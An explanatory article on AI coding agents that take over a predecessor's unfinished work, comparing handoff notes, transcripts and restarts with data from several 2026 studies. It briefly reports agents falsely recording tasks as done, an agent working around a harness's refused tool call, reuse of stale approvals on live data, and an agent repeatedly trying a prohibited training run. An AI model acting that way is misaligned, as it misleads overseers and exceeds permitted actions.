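# Taking over another AI agent's unfinished work: what to trust and what to re-verify

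## What a successor agent inherits

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by operating software. It reads and edits files, runs commands and calls outside services, sometimes for hours with little human help. An agent often stops before finishing, and a second agent picks up the work. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) call the first agent the predecessor and the second the successor. The transfer of unfinished work is a handoff, and the successor's work after it is a takeover. The successor may be a different model or a new session of the same one.

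A successor agent has no memory of the work it is taking over. It has the files and perhaps a log of the earlier run or a note, and some of this may be wrong. The successor risks building on the earlier agent's mistakes if it checks nothing, but checking everything takes time and money. What it can safely trust depends first on the kinds of material it has received.

### How an agent run works

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" (an LLM is a large language model). According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the model receives a request and a list of tools, and replies with text, a request to use one or more tools, or both. A surrounding program, the harness, runs the tools and returns the results to the model. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool, and that reply is its final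 answer. For example, an agent asked to fix some failing tests might take four turns: it runs the tests and sees three failures, reads two files, edits one of them and reruns the tests, then answers that it has fixed the bug.

All the information a model has about its task during a run is in the context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. The request, every file the model reads and every command's output take up space there. When the window is nearly full, many harnesses compact it by replacing the older part of the conversation with a summary. Anthropic tells users that compaction can lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation.

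An agent's file edits are on disk as soon as the tool makes them, and they stay there after the run ends. The coding agent Claude Code also saves each message, tool call and result to a log on disk, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. However, a new session starts with an empty conversation unless someone reopens the old one. So by default, a successor can see its predecessor's changes to the files but not the reasons for them.

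### Why runs stop midway

An agent may leave work unfinished because its context window fills up and the harness or the user starts a new session instead of compacting the old one. A run can also end when it reaches a developer's limit on turns or spending, the network fails, the process crashes, or the user cancels. Sometimes the user wants a different model for the rest of the job. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026) describes users who switch to a stronger model when a cheap one struggles, or to a cheaper one once the hard part seems finished.

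A task may also be left unfinished because someone puts it aside for other work. *Switch-SWE* (Chang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested seven coding agents on 200 programming tasks, once straight through and once with stages of four other unfinished tasks in between. Each task kept its own copy of the files, and the same agent carried on in the same conversation. Even so, the share of tasks solved fell by an average of 11.5 percentage points when the agents had to switch. In the logs, they confused one task's requirements with another's and lost track of their progress. No second agent was involved, so the drop came from interruption alone.

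What a successor inherits depends on how the previous run stopped. An agent normally writes its summary last, so the summary is the first thing lost when a run stops abruptly. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, a run returns final text only if it succeeds. A run that hits its turn or budget cap returns an error code and an identifier for resuming the session, and a connection or process failure may return no result message at all. In these cases, the successor has notes only if the previous agent wrote them while it worked.

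The log can be lost too. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early version of Anthropic's hosted agent service that kept the log, the harness and the workspace in a single container (an isolated software environment). When the container failed, the session was lost. Anthropic then moved the log outside the container, so that a new harness can fetch it and resume from the last recorded event.

### The layers of inherited state

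Suppose an online shop's order service stores each customer's address in a field named `addr`, and a user asks an agent to rename it `shipping_address` throughout. The agent edits six files and writes "tests pass, migration done" in a notes file. Its run ends after it has converted half the rows of the staging database, a copy on which developers try out changes.

The inherited state is everything the successor receives from its predecessor, and its parts can be passed on separately. Ganz and colleagues always kept the predecessor's edited files, but gave the successor either the full log, a summary of it, or no history. For comparison, they also estimated the cost of restarting without the log or the edits.

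**The original request** defines what counts as finished, and the predecessor didn't write it. KC and Budathoki told their successor agents to treat it as the source of truth for requirements. It can still be out of date, because users add and correct requirements while an agent works, and those changes may exist only in the conversation. If the user said during a field rename that the invoicing code must keep the old name, a successor that reads only the first message will rename the field there too.

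**The working tree** is the project's files on disk, including edits not yet committed to version control. It is the best evidence of what the code now is, because the successor can read and run it, but it is poor evidence of intent. KC and Budathoki note that bare files don't convey the reasons for edits, the purpose of scratch files, hidden assumptions, or the results of earlier checks. If a seventh file in the order service still uses `addr`, the successor can't tell from the file whether the predecessor hadn't reached it yet or left it alone because a delivery company's software reads the old name.

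For agents that operate a whole computer, this layer includes more than project files. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026) describes a system in which a new agent can start from a clone of its predecessor's virtual machine, including browser tabs, open applications, half-typed text and downloads. The instructions rule this out when the old state is corrupt or irrelevant, for instance after a browser crash. This rule assumes that someone can recognize when the state is corrupt or irrelevant.

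**The transcript** is the step-by-step log of the predecessor's reasoning, tool calls and results. The tool results are strong evidence because they come from the tools rather than the model's memory, but each describes only the state at the time of the call. The reasoning is the predecessor's opinion and includes dead ends.

A successor with a complete log also has to work out the current state of the task. Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, gave GPT-5.4 the full history of 739 synthetic unfinished tasks, and it met every requirement in 57.9% of them. When they supplied the expected state directly, the figure rose to 85.3%. Some of the gap is unsurprising because the expected state is close to being the answer, but the rest suggests that reading a history correctly is difficult.

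**Handoff notes** are a summary or form, usually written by the predecessor, that records what it did and what remains. They are quick to read and, like transcripts, can save a successor much effort, but by themselves they prove only that the predecessor wrote them. "Migration done" might mean that the agent wrote the conversion script, added the new column, or converted every row. Only checking the database can show whether every row was converted. Li and colleagues warn that a false record of completion could lead a later model to skip work that still needs doing.

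In the structured notes that KC and Budathoki tested, a program filled in the changed files and the last test command from the logs, and a model wrote the fields on remaining uncertainty and next steps. A successor has more reason to rely on the fields the program filled in.

**Test results** can mislead a successor, even though they look like the most reliable part of what it inherits. A passing test covers only what it checks, in the code as it stood when the test ran. The predecessor may have run its tests after editing the fifth file and then edited the sixth, which is why the form in *Handoff Debt* has a field for the outcome of checks run after the latest source change, rather than just the latest outcome. Or the tests may build a small temporary database in the new format every time, in which case they pass regardless of the state of the staging rows. A failure can also mislead if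 the test was already failing before the predecessor started.

**External effects** are changes outside the workspace, such as payments, emails and database writes. The successor can often inspect them directly, and a count of unconverted rows is better evidence than any note about them. But it has to know where to look, and the six edited files may not show that the conversion ever started. Undoing the file edits also does not undo the external effects. Claude Code snapshots each file before editing it so that a user can return to the saved state, but Anthropic says that these checkpoints cannot cover actions on databases, outside services or deployments. A transcript may also end with a call that has no recorded reply, which leaves open whether the call took effect and whether repeating it would do the same thing twice.

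**Permissions** govern which tools and systems an agent may use, and with whose approval. Developers set them for each run, so the successor's may differ from the predecessor's. The old permissions can help the successor rule out some errors. For example, an agent with no write access to the live database cannot have half-converted it, provided the restriction held. They can also explain odd code. Anthropic notes that Claude typically tries another approach when a harness refuses a tool call, so a clumsy workaround may be the result of a refusal. Old approvals are dangerous to reuse. A user who told the predecessor to go ahead on staging approved only that action, and a successor that treats the remark as standing consent might run the conversion on live orders.

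### Four conditions of inherited work

Each piece of inherited work may be correct and complete, correct but unfinished, or wrong, and the successor can't tell which until it has evidence. Pieces of the same handoff can be in different conditions. In the order service, the six edits could be correct and complete while the database is half finished and the note about it is false.

KC and Budathoki give a rough count of the states a successor might inherit. They had one model, Qwen3.6-27B, start 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software issues with hidden tests, and froze its work at fixed points, such as the first edit to the source code. This produced 181 states. According to the hidden tests, the task was already solved in 61 of them and not solved in 110, and in the other 10 the model had broken something that worked before.

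The 110 include both good starts and mistakes, because the test still fails in either case. So at least 10 of the 181 are wrong, and the true number could be much higher. These proportions don't carry over to other settings, because they depend on one fairly small model and on where the experimenters chose to interrupt it. A real successor has no hidden tests to check against, so it would start without knowing which of the 181 are sound.

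Finished work needs care too, because a successor can break it. Of the 61 states that were already solved at handoff, successors that received only the files kept between 77% and 95% solved, depending on the model, and ended with incorrect solutions in the rest.

When an agent is interrupted, its successor can't assume that it was willing to leave the work as it stands, as it could if the agent had finished normally. An edit may be half applied, with a field renamed where it is defined but not where it is used. A debugging line or a disabled test may still be there because the agent meant to clean up at the end. Planned checks may never have run. In *Handoff Debt*, 75 of the 181 states come from the moment just after the first source edit, before any test of that edit.

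A written "done" is weaker evidence if the agent was nearing its context limit. Anthropic found that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended tasks too early as it approached that limit. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer did this.

### Three responses

The successor in the order service can continue, accepting "tests pass, migration done" as true and moving on to the rest of the request. It can restart from the original request, discarding the transcript and the six edits, although the converted rows stay converted. Or it can first re-verify the work using evidence other than the predecessor's word, by rerunning the tests on the current files and counting the rows still in the old format, and then build only on what those checks confirm.

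## The case for continuing from the predecessor's record

A successor that continues from the record can use the work its predecessor has already done. In the order service, the predecessor spent time finding the six files as well as editing them, and it may have learned which tests cover them and which fixes fail. A successor that ignores the record has to learn all this again. If it restarts the task, it could also repeat a payment or an email that the predecessor already sent.

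An agent that restarts a long task may never finish it. *When a Task Doesn't Finish*, a practitioner's guide to handoff documents, warns that tasks outgrow a single session far more often than people expect, partly because their use of context is unpredictable. A new session that starts such a task from nothing is likely to run out of context at about the same point. People who run agents for many hours therefore plan for continuation. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), coding agents played games for hours and sometimes crashed or froze. A supervising program then started a new conversation, left the game and files unchanged, and prompted the new session to work out the situation from them. *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark of agents doing AI research, also resumes interrupted runs, because a restart wastes computing time and loses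 the agent's understanding of the code, its experimental findings and its plan.

Some knowledge can't be rediscovered, however much work the successor does. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) tested two models on a small project with two interchangeable login modules, only one of which the team had approved. The code didn't show which one. In five trials each, the models always repeated the earlier mistake when they had no memory of the previous session, and never did when they had it. The experiment's design almost guarantees this result, but real projects contain many such unrecorded decisions. The user's instruction about the invoicing code is an example, because it isn't in the files.

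### The cost of rediscovery

KC and Budathoki define "handoff debt" as the extra effort a successor needs because it lacks its predecessor's context. To measure it, they had successors take over from the 181 frozen states described earlier. Those states came from 75 tasks rated at between 15 minutes and four hours of work. They froze runs at the first edit to the source code, at the first test or build result that followed, and at the first edit made in response to a failure, a point only 31 runs reached.

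Each successor started from the same files and request, and received either nothing more, the predecessor's full log, a prose summary or a structured note. The successors were Qwen3.6-27B (also the predecessor), Gemma 4 31B and Devstral Small 2 24B, all open models small enough to run on a single workstation. Across 2,172 runs, KC and Budathoki counted events (each action by the model and each result it got back) and totaled the prompt tokens (the word fragments the model reads) over all its calls.

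| Successor | Record supplied | Tasks solved | Median events | Prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Files only | 46.4% | 99 | 1.63M |
| Qwen | Full log | 52.5% | 41 | 0.81M |
| Qwen | Summary | 51.4% | 53 | 0.60M |
| Qwen | Structured note | 50.8% | 55 | 0.66M |
| Gemma | Files only | 42.5% | 49 | 0.74M |
| Gemma | Full log | 49.2% | 21 | 0.30M |
| Gemma | Summary | 44.2% | 33 | 0.32M |
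| Gemma | Structured note | 43.6% | 39 | 0.32M |
| Devstral | Files only | 34.3% | 175 | 3.94M |
| Devstral | Full log | 49.2% | 73 | 1.66M |
| Devstral | Summary | 43.6% | 123 | 2.30M |
| Devstral | Structured note | 44.8% | 125 | 2.30M |

Every kind of record reduced the work for every successor, by 20–59% measured in events and 42–63% measured in tokens. With the full log, the median opening prompt was 87,000 characters, about twelve times the 7,200 with files alone. The full log still saved tokens overall because the successor needed far fewer turns, and a model processes the whole conversation again on each turn.

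KC and Budathoki still found a saving when they repeated 40 of the Qwen takeovers three times. They also used Gemma and Devstral as predecessors, and the full log reduced the median number of events in all nine pairings of predecessor and successor. Their token counts leave out the tokens used to produce the notes. That number is probably small by comparison, because a model has to read a log of perhaps 20,000 tokens once and write at most 1,600, while a summary saved the Qwen successor about a million.

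All four conditions in the study keep the predecessor's edits, and none is a restart. The savings are therefore evidence for reading the record once the successor has decided to keep the files, but not evidence that keeping them was the right decision.

### Finishing the work and leaving it alone

Having the record made much less difference to the number of tasks solved. All nine differences in the table favour having a record, but four are too small to distinguish from chance at the usual 5% level. KC and Budathoki did not adjust for making nine comparisons. Dividing the threshold by nine, a simple and strict adjustment, leaves only the three Devstral gains statistically significant. The uncertainty is probably even larger, since several of the 181 states can come from the same task.

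The overall solved rates also combine two jobs. The successor had to finish the task in the 110 unresolved states, but in the 61 that were already solved, about a third of the total, it only had to avoid breaking a correct solution. When Qwen had only the files, 54 of the 84 runs that ended with a correct solution had also started with one.

| Successor | Starting state | Files only | Full log | Summary | Structured note |
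|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Unresolved (110) | 23.6% | 27.3% | 28.2% | 26.4% |
| Qwen | Already solved (61) | 88.5% | 93.4% | 91.8% | 95.1% |
| Gemma | Unresolved (110) | 17.3% | 23.6% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Gemma | Already solved (61) | 95.1% | 96.7% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| Devstral | Unresolved (110) | 13.6% | 24.5% | 16.4% | 20.9% |
| Devstral | Already solved (61) | 77.0% | 95.1% | 98.4% | 93.4% |

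With a summary, Devstral ended with 17 more correct solutions than it did with the files alone. Thirteen of those came from states that were already solved and only three from unresolved ones, so the summary mostly helped Devstral leave good work alone. That is useful because a successor that doesn't know why an edit is there may undo it, but it is different from helping an agent finish a hard task. On unresolved tasks, no successor exceeded 28.2% with any record, and Gemma did slightly worse with notes than without.

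The full log helped most in the remaining ten states, where the predecessor had broken something that used to work. Qwen repaired eight of the ten with the log and four without it, while Gemma and Devstral each repaired four with it and none without. Ten cases are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the result is plausible because a log shows which edit came just before the damage.

Records also helped more when they contained test results. After the first source edit, before any test of that edit, a structured note did not raise Qwen's solved rate and slightly lowered Gemma's. At the 31 points that followed a failed check, the full log raised Qwen's rate from 35.5% to 48.4% and Devstral's from 19.4% to 38.7%. By then the log recorded what the predecessor had tested and how the test had failed, which the files alone don't show.

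### Taking over from a stronger model

A record can also contain better reasoning than the successor could produce alone. In *AgentBaton*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had expensive models start a task and cheaper ones finish it. They trained a small detector to time the handoff, based on whether there was a substantial draft, some feedback from running or inspecting it, and only local repairs left to do. On 113 long programming tasks, Qwen 3.8 27B solved 29.2% alone. When it took over from Kimi K3, a stronger model, about a third of the way through on average, the pair solved 72.6%. Kimi K3 alone solved 73.5%, and the handoff cut the cost by 72.9%, counting Qwen as free because it can run on the user's own hardware.

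Qwen inherited both the files and the history in that test, so the result doesn't show how much each one helped. Ganz and colleagues compared handoffs with and without the history. When Claude Haiku 4.5 took over from the stronger Claude Opus 4.7, it solved 65.6% of tasks with the full log and 60.9% with only the edited files, and the runs without the log cost more. When GPT-5.6 Luna took over from the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, it solved 81.0% with the log and 75.4% without it. In both families, the files provided a good part of the benefit, and the log added to it.

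The log can help even when the inherited code doesn't work. In one case in *AgentBaton*, the model GLM-5.3 was writing a file compressor whose output crashed the decompressor. Qwen failed when it took over at that point. In a second run, Qwen took over after GLM-5.3 had traced the fault to a small part of the encoding but hadn't fixed it. Qwen then rewrote the encoder and passed.

In the Kimi K3 result, the detector chose a moment when the work looked ready to hand over, but a crash can come at any time. Ganz and colleagues switched models at preset step counts, whatever the state of the work, and the cheaper models still did better than when working alone. But even at the moments the detector chose, the cheaper model lost 5% or more of the stronger one's accuracy in 10 of 22 combinations of models and benchmarks. When a strong model takes over from a weak one, restarting can be cheaper and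 more accurate than continuing.

### What a handoff note contains

In the structured note from *Handoff Debt*, a program lists the changed files, the latest tests, and other files the run left behind, and it labels the state of the work. The model describes its understanding of the problem, the work completed, the evidence and errors it saw, its uncertainty, the next steps, and how to roll back.

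For the order service, such a note would list the six files and the last test run under the program's part. A careful predecessor would also write, under remaining uncertainty, that the conversion script was still running on the staging database, which "Tests pass, migration done" leaves out.

KC and Budathoki state that no hidden-test results went into the text the model wrote, but they don't say the same about the label for the state of the work. If the label drew on hidden tests, it gave the successor information that no real successor would have. That can't have made much difference, since structured notes were not consistently better than the other records at protecting finished work.

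The fixed fields sometimes helped and sometimes obscured important information. On one task, the successor succeeded only with the structured note, which identified the bug, the relevant test and the doubt about the predecessor's partial fix. On another, the structured note left it unclear whether the tests had passed, and the successor failed with it but succeeded with the log and with the summary. On a third, the successor succeeded only with the full log. Each result comes from a single run, so luck may explain some of the differences.

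KC and Budathoki also warned every successor in its prompt that the earlier work might be wrong and that the previous agent's notes were not ground truth. They asked it to verify important claims against the current files, preserve changes that already satisfied the request, and avoid starting over unless the changes were clearly wrong. The savings therefore come from successors that were told to check. Event and token counts don't show how much checking they did, but the experiment doesn't support accepting a note without checking it against the code.

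Other designs divide the record by how long its contents stay useful. *ESAA-Conversational* (2026) describes a system with separate files for the handoff, the current state, lasting decisions and open tasks. A new agent reads those first and looks up parts of the full log only when it needs them. This avoids filling the context window with old messages while keeping the evidence available. *Handover*, a proposed note format, comes with a program that compares a note's claims with the project and reports those that no longer hold. Its author has tried it on one scenario, with one trial per condition.

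Someone also has to keep the record up to date. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), a program reset the agent every hour, because after a few hours it grew less active and fell into idle loops. Five minutes before each reset, the program prompted the agent to update its memory files. That works for a planned handoff, but an agent that crashes gets no warning. Classmethod's *I Tested How Far Task Progress Management Can Be Automated with Beads* (2026) describes replacing handoff documents with an issue tracker, which holds the state outside any session. A new session could load the state automatically, but a person still had to make sure it was updated.

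### Structured state, recent messages or the full history

*Handoff Debt* compared records of very different lengths, but Li and colleagues held length constant in their benchmark, HSC-Bench. It combines the 739 synthetic tasks described earlier with 300 based on real code, for 1,039 in total. For each task, GPT-4.1 read the predecessor's history and wrote a structured state listing the relevant facts, commitments, actions taken and work remaining. Li and colleagues compared this with a recent transcript, which was the last part of the history in its original words, cut to the same number of tokens. Six models acted as successors.

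In the 300 code tasks, the successor had to name the files and lines relevant to a software issue after the predecessor had taken ten steps. All six models did better with structured state. GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.075 to 0.229 on a scale where 1 means finding exactly the right lines. The gains were largest where the predecessor had come across a relevant file early and then moved on to something else. By then, the recent transcript no longer included the file's name, but the structured state usually did. Much of this benefit doesn't depend on the successor's skill, since a simple program that copied the file names out of the structured state found the right files about as well as the models did, though it was much worse at finding the right lines.

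The 739 continuation tasks tested whether the successor carried forward what was already settled. In 205 it had to report a user's earlier choices along with later changes, in 386 it handled customer orders with simulated tools, and in 148 it wrote a progress report on unfinished coding work. GPT-5.4 met every criterion in 42.8% of tasks with a prose summary, 44.7% with the recent transcript, 52.1% with structured state and 57.9% with the full history. Some summaries had been cut short to fit the length limit, but structured state still had a higher average score than the prose summary on tasks where the summary was intact.

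Kimi K2's results show why one average can mislead. With structured state, its mean score fell from 82.8 to 79.5 out of 100, but the share of tasks in which it met every criterion rose from 27.5% to 36.5%. It got better at reporting a user's choices and worse at handling orders, so a developer choosing a format for it would need to know which of these the remaining work involved.

In HSC-Bench, all six models met every criterion most often with the full history. *ContinuityBench* interrupted GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash during customer-service, app and terminal tasks, and average success fell from 41.7% to 28.0%. In that study, however, a structured summary alone beat the summary plus the full action history in 11 of 18 settings, and the traces showed that the richer context steered some successors too strongly. The difference may lie in the tasks. HSC-Bench mostly tests accurate reporting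 of the past, which favours having the full history, while an agent acting in a live environment also has to notice what has changed.

How the successor gets the history also matters. In *AgentBaton*, Qwen took over from Kimi K3 30% of the way through the programming tasks. It solved 69.9% of them when the history was already in its context and 56.6% when it had to look the history up in a log file. When the handoff came 75% of the way through, the two methods gave the same result. A successor may need the full reasoning while the approach is still being worked out, but much less of it once the code is nearly done.

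### Using the record and testing it

Having the right information doesn't guarantee that a successor will use it. In 19 of the order tasks in HSC-Bench, both kinds of record clearly showed that the predecessor had already updated a customer's address. Across the six models, the successor repeated the update in two of 114 runs with structured state, both on the same task. This error is rare but less excusable than most. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) reports a more persistent case, in which a researcher kept a file of known findings for agents tuning a model. Although the file explicitly prohibited training for 100 epochs (passes through the data), the agent tried it at least six times over several runs.

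The main studies also leave some doubt about how large the benefits would be elsewhere. The successors in *Handoff Debt* were small models. A stronger model might save less because it could reconstruct the predecessor's reasoning faster, or save more because it could make better use of the record. Its scores on ordinary tasks may be a poor guide to how much it would benefit. In *Recovery-Bench*, which starts agents from the histories of failed attempts, GPT-5 performed relatively poorly from a clean start but much better when recovering from another agent's mistakes.

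The task selection in HSC-Bench favours structured state over recent transcripts. Apart from the easy tasks, Li and colleagues kept only those where a trial run with recent messages scored at most 85% and a run with the full history did reasonably well. The gains also depend on the scoring. When they also required a particular field to match the order's status, structured state's improvement in tasks fully passed became a loss for five of the six models, though only one of those losses was clearly distinguishable from chance.

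HSC-Bench treats the history as true, which is a deeper problem for the case for continuing. For eight of the criteria on conversation tasks, the correct answer is whatever the assistant first said on the subject, so a successor that noticed a bad choice and corrected it would lose the point. In the file-work tasks, successors could not open a file or run a test, so they could not check whether the record was right. They often reported it incorrectly too. In 66.2% of cases with structured state, they correctly stated whether the tests had passed, compared with 68.0% with recent transcripts. Always answering "no" would have scored about 57%.

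*Handoff Debt* did let successors run tests, but the experimenters never planted a false claim in the notes or counted the errors already there. They saw some successors trust a predecessor's mistaken interpretation and waste effort pursuing it. Neither study therefore shows how much of the saving would remain if a claim such as "migration done" were false.

Zhang and Lin (2026), in *After the Fix*, found that the history of an uncorrected failure can leave an agent worse off than no history. They gave an agent the full history of a failed task and then a new, related task. On 100 such pairs from insurance and consulting, the agent completed 23 of the new tasks, compared with 42 when it had no history. When the history also included the user's feedback and a successful repair, it completed 67. In two other settings, based on banking, law and consulting work, neither version of the history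 made much difference. The agent was starting a new task in all of these tests, so the results are only indirect evidence about takeovers.

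## The case for discarding the predecessor's work

Discarding inherited work makes most sense when the predecessor was a weaker model or had gone off track. A struggling agent leaves a long transcript, and loading it adds to the cost of every turn. The successor then has to find the wrong conclusions and undo the edits that followed from them. A capable model might solve the task from the original request at lower cost. The old reasoning may also mislead the successor. Son, Yoon and colleagues (2026) restart tasks in *SWE-Router* partly because, they say, a strong model that reads a weak model's reasoning is biased toward its mistakes, though they don't test this claim.

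A successor can discard only the transcript, or the edits as well. Suppose the agent that renamed `addr` wrongly decided that the delivery company's software accepts the new name, and changed the address export code to use it. A successor that has the full transcript may treat this decision as settled. If it has only the files, it finds the changed export code without an explanation. If it restarts by restoring the original files from version control, it sees neither the decision nor the changed code, but the database stays half converted.

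### Continuing compared with restarting

Ganz and colleagues compared these options on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They paired the cheap, weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 with the expensive, stronger Claude Opus 4.7, and likewise GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model handed work to its partner at seven points, between the 5th and 50th percentiles of its usual run length on tasks of similar difficulty.

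Along with the edited files, the successor received one of four records: the full transcript, a summary by the predecessor, a summary it wrote itself after reading the transcript, or only a message that another agent had worked on the task. Seven switch points, four kinds of record and two directions make 56 settings per pair, and running each model alone brings the total to 58. Testing both pairs on 500 tasks in every setting took 58,000 runs. Some runs finished before the switch, so Ganz and colleagues compared only the tasks on which a handoff happened with all four kinds of record.

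They did not run the restarts separately. They took the strong model's result from its ordinary run on the same task, then added the cost of the weak model's work up to the switch. A restart therefore has the strong model's normal solved rate by construction. These are the averages over the seven switch points when the strong model took over from the weak one:

| What the strong model received | Claude: solved | Claude: cost per task | GPT: solved | GPT: cost per task |
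|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files and full transcript | 69.2% | $1.61 | 67.5% | $0.36 |
| Files and predecessor's summary | 71.8% | $0.75 | 68.8% | $0.27 |
| Files and its own summary | 69.6% | $0.98 | 68.8% | $0.43 |
| Files only | 72.4% | $0.81 | 79.7% | $0.50 |
| Nothing (restart) | 79.2% | $0.90 | 83.7% | $0.51 |
| *Weak model alone* | 60.7% | $0.40 | 58.7% | $0.06 |
| *Strong model alone* | 79.2% | $0.72 | 83.7% | $0.47 |

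For the Claude pair, restarting solved ten percentage points more tasks than continuing with the full transcript and cost 44% less, even counting Haiku's discarded work. Letting Haiku finish its run and then starting Opus from scratch would still have cost only $1.12. For the GPT pair, restarting solved 16.2 percentage points more tasks but cost 15 cents more per task, or roughly 90 cents for each additional task solved. The extra spending is worthwhile if a failure takes up an hour of an engineer's time, but not if failures matter little.

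Ganz and colleagues measure how much of the strong model's advantage survives a handoff. They call this quality recovery:

recovery = 100 × (handoff − weak model alone) ÷ (strong model alone − weak model alone)

A score of 0 means the strong model added nothing, and 100 means it did as well as it would have alone. For the Claude pair with the full transcript, the averages in the table give 100 × (69.2 − 60.7) ÷ (79.2 − 60.7), or 45.9%. Ganz and colleagues report 47% because they calculate recovery at each switch point before averaging. The GPT figure is 36%. So in both pairs, a strong model that continued from the full transcript lost more than half its advantage.

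Recovery also fell as the weak model did more of the work. It averaged 57% for the Claude pair at the three earliest switch points and 39% at the four later ones. For the GPT pair it fell from 44% to 30%.

### What the transcript cost

Most of the extra cost came from rereading the transcript. The strong model took a similar number of steps with the full transcript as with the predecessor's summary, but each step cost 2.2 times as much for the Claude pair and 1.6 times as much for the GPT pair.

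The inherited work saved Opus little effort. Haiku worked for about 47 steps before the switch. Subtracting those steps from the average step counts leaves about 27 for Opus to finish with the full transcript, compared with 31 from a clean start.

In the GPT pair, by contrast, Sol took about 17 steps from a clean start and 15 with only Luna's files, but just 7 when it also had Luna's transcript. It solved far fewer tasks with the transcript, possibly because it often accepted Luna's account that the work was nearly done, though average step counts aren't enough to confirm this.

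Dropping the transcript while keeping the files raised the solved rate by 3.1 percentage points for the Claude pair (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 5.0) and 12.2 points for the GPT pair (9.2 to 15.4). For Opus, a summary by the predecessor worked about as well as no record and cost slightly less. For Sol, the summary was barely better than the full transcript. Ganz and colleagues also tried keeping the transcript but telling Opus that a different model had produced it. This raised the solved rate only from 69.3% to 70.5%, so telling the successor that another model wrote the transcript is a weak substitute for removing it.

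### Whether the files explain the remaining gap

Even with only the inherited files and no transcript, Opus's solve rate was 6.8 points lower than after a restart, and Sol's was 4.0 points lower. The model and the request were the same in both cases, so the inherited files are the likely cause. A wrong edit can break something or mislead the next agent about where the fix belongs.

However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the files, because the successor also received an instruction to continue solving the task, which may have discouraged it from starting over. Ganz and colleagues give confidence intervals for comparisons among the four kinds of record, but not for this gap. With one run per task in each setting, chance could account for some of it.

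*SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that files alone can hold a successor back. The researchers collected 198 states in which a predecessor had declared a task complete but hidden tests still failed. The tasks came from DeepSWE, a set of long programming jobs, and Terminal-Bench, where agents operate a whole machine. Five models received the original request and the inherited state, with no transcript and no hint that the work had failed. The researchers compared the results with those from the same models starting the same tasks from scratch.

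Every model did worse with the inherited work. On DeepSWE, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 72.2% to 20.0%, and even the least affected model, Qwen 3.8 Flash, fell from 51.1% to 30.6%. The work looked nearly finished, since the median DeepSWE state passed 98.4% of the hidden tests. The models could also fix most of what was wrong. Depending on the model, they passed 72.8% to 88.4% of the tests that the inherited work failed when they started clean, but only 14.4% to 47.7% when they continued from that work.

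The inherited edits seem to have narrowed where the models worked. When the predecessor had not edited a file that the correct solution changes, the models edited that file in 40.5% to 47.9% of clean starts but in only 6.7% to 15.0% of continuations. The models could have discarded the inherited changes at any time, but none did, so a developer who wants a restart probably has to impose it before the successor begins.

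These losses are much larger than the gaps in the Handoff Tax experiment, partly because *SWE-Residual* contains only failed work. Haiku and Luna would have solved around 60% of their tasks on their own, so many of the files they handed over were probably sound. The files could plausibly explain the 6.8- and 4.0-point gaps, but nobody has measured how much of each gap they caused.

### When the predecessor's work is worth keeping

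The advice reverses when the predecessor is the stronger model. As the previous section described, Haiku and Luna did worse without the stronger model's transcript. Quality recovery fell from 50% to 28% for Claude and from 79% to 53% for GPT. Both models also needed more steps than they did with a summary, 1.6 and 2.0 times as many, probably because they had to rediscover what the stronger model already knew. A full restart would have been worse still. Working alone, Haiku solved 54.6% of these tasks and Luna 63.6%, which is 11.0 and 17.4 points less than with the inherited files and transcript.

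On the hardest tasks, Opus cost less when it took over Haiku's files without the full transcript than when it did the whole task itself. A restart can never cost less than Opus alone, because it includes a full Opus run. These handoffs recovered between 65% and 74% of Opus's advantage. There were only about 24 such tasks at each switch point, and Ganz and colleagues treat the result as exploratory.

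Inherited progress was also more useful in web research than in programming. On 200 difficult questions from BrowseComp, a test of finding information online, Sol recovered 95.8% of its advantage when it took over from Luna with the full transcript. This may be because a page Luna found remains useful even if Luna misread it, and a bad search leaves no broken files behind. But continuing cost more than restarting. Sol needed 30.4 steps after the handoff and 33.4 when starting from scratch, and saving three steps didn't cover the cost of carrying Luna's transcript.

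In a test of 535 tasks where the user revealed the requirements one message at a time, Opus cost $0.056 per task when it continued Haiku's work, compared with $0.080 when it handled the whole conversation. When continuing, Opus recovered 86% of its advantage over Haiku. Haiku could not have finished these tasks before the switch, because the user had not yet given the last requirement.

Ganz and colleagues tested removing or summarizing the transcript only on SWE-bench Verified, with two pairs of models from two companies. The costs depend on those companies' prices and discounts for repeated text. The researchers also fixed the switch points in advance, whereas a user normally changes models because the first one is struggling. Work inherited from a struggling model would be worse than average, so the experiment may understate how much restarting helps in those cases.

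### Using a partial run only to choose the model

If a weak model is cheap to run, a developer can have it attempt a few steps to learn how hard the task is, then discard the work. Son and colleagues built SWE-Router on this idea. A cheap model works on a programming task for up to four turns. A second, small model then reads the partial transcript and estimates how likely the cheap model is to succeed. If the estimate is high enough, the cheap model continues. Otherwise, a strong model starts from the original request without seeing the earlier attempt.

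Their cheap models were GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, and their strong model was Gemini 3 Pro. Running 500 tasks cost $391 with Gemini and $23 with DeepSeek, so a few wasted DeepSeek turns add little to the bill. The cost gap between Haiku and Opus is much smaller, and with that pair the discarded work added 18 cents to a 72-cent run.

Son and colleagues scored the trade-off between cost and tasks solved on a scale where 1 means solving as many tasks as the strong model at the cheap model's cost. With DeepSeek, the score was 0.627 when the router used only the request and 0.780 when it also used two turns of work. With GPT-5 mini, the best score from the request alone was 0.565, and adding four turns of work raised it to 0.709. These scores come from only 100 tasks kept out of training, and on a second test set, adding the partial run lowered GPT-5 mini's score. Son and colleagues never let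 the strong model continue from the cheap model's work, so their results support using a partial run as evidence about the task but don't show that discarding it afterward is better than continuing from it.
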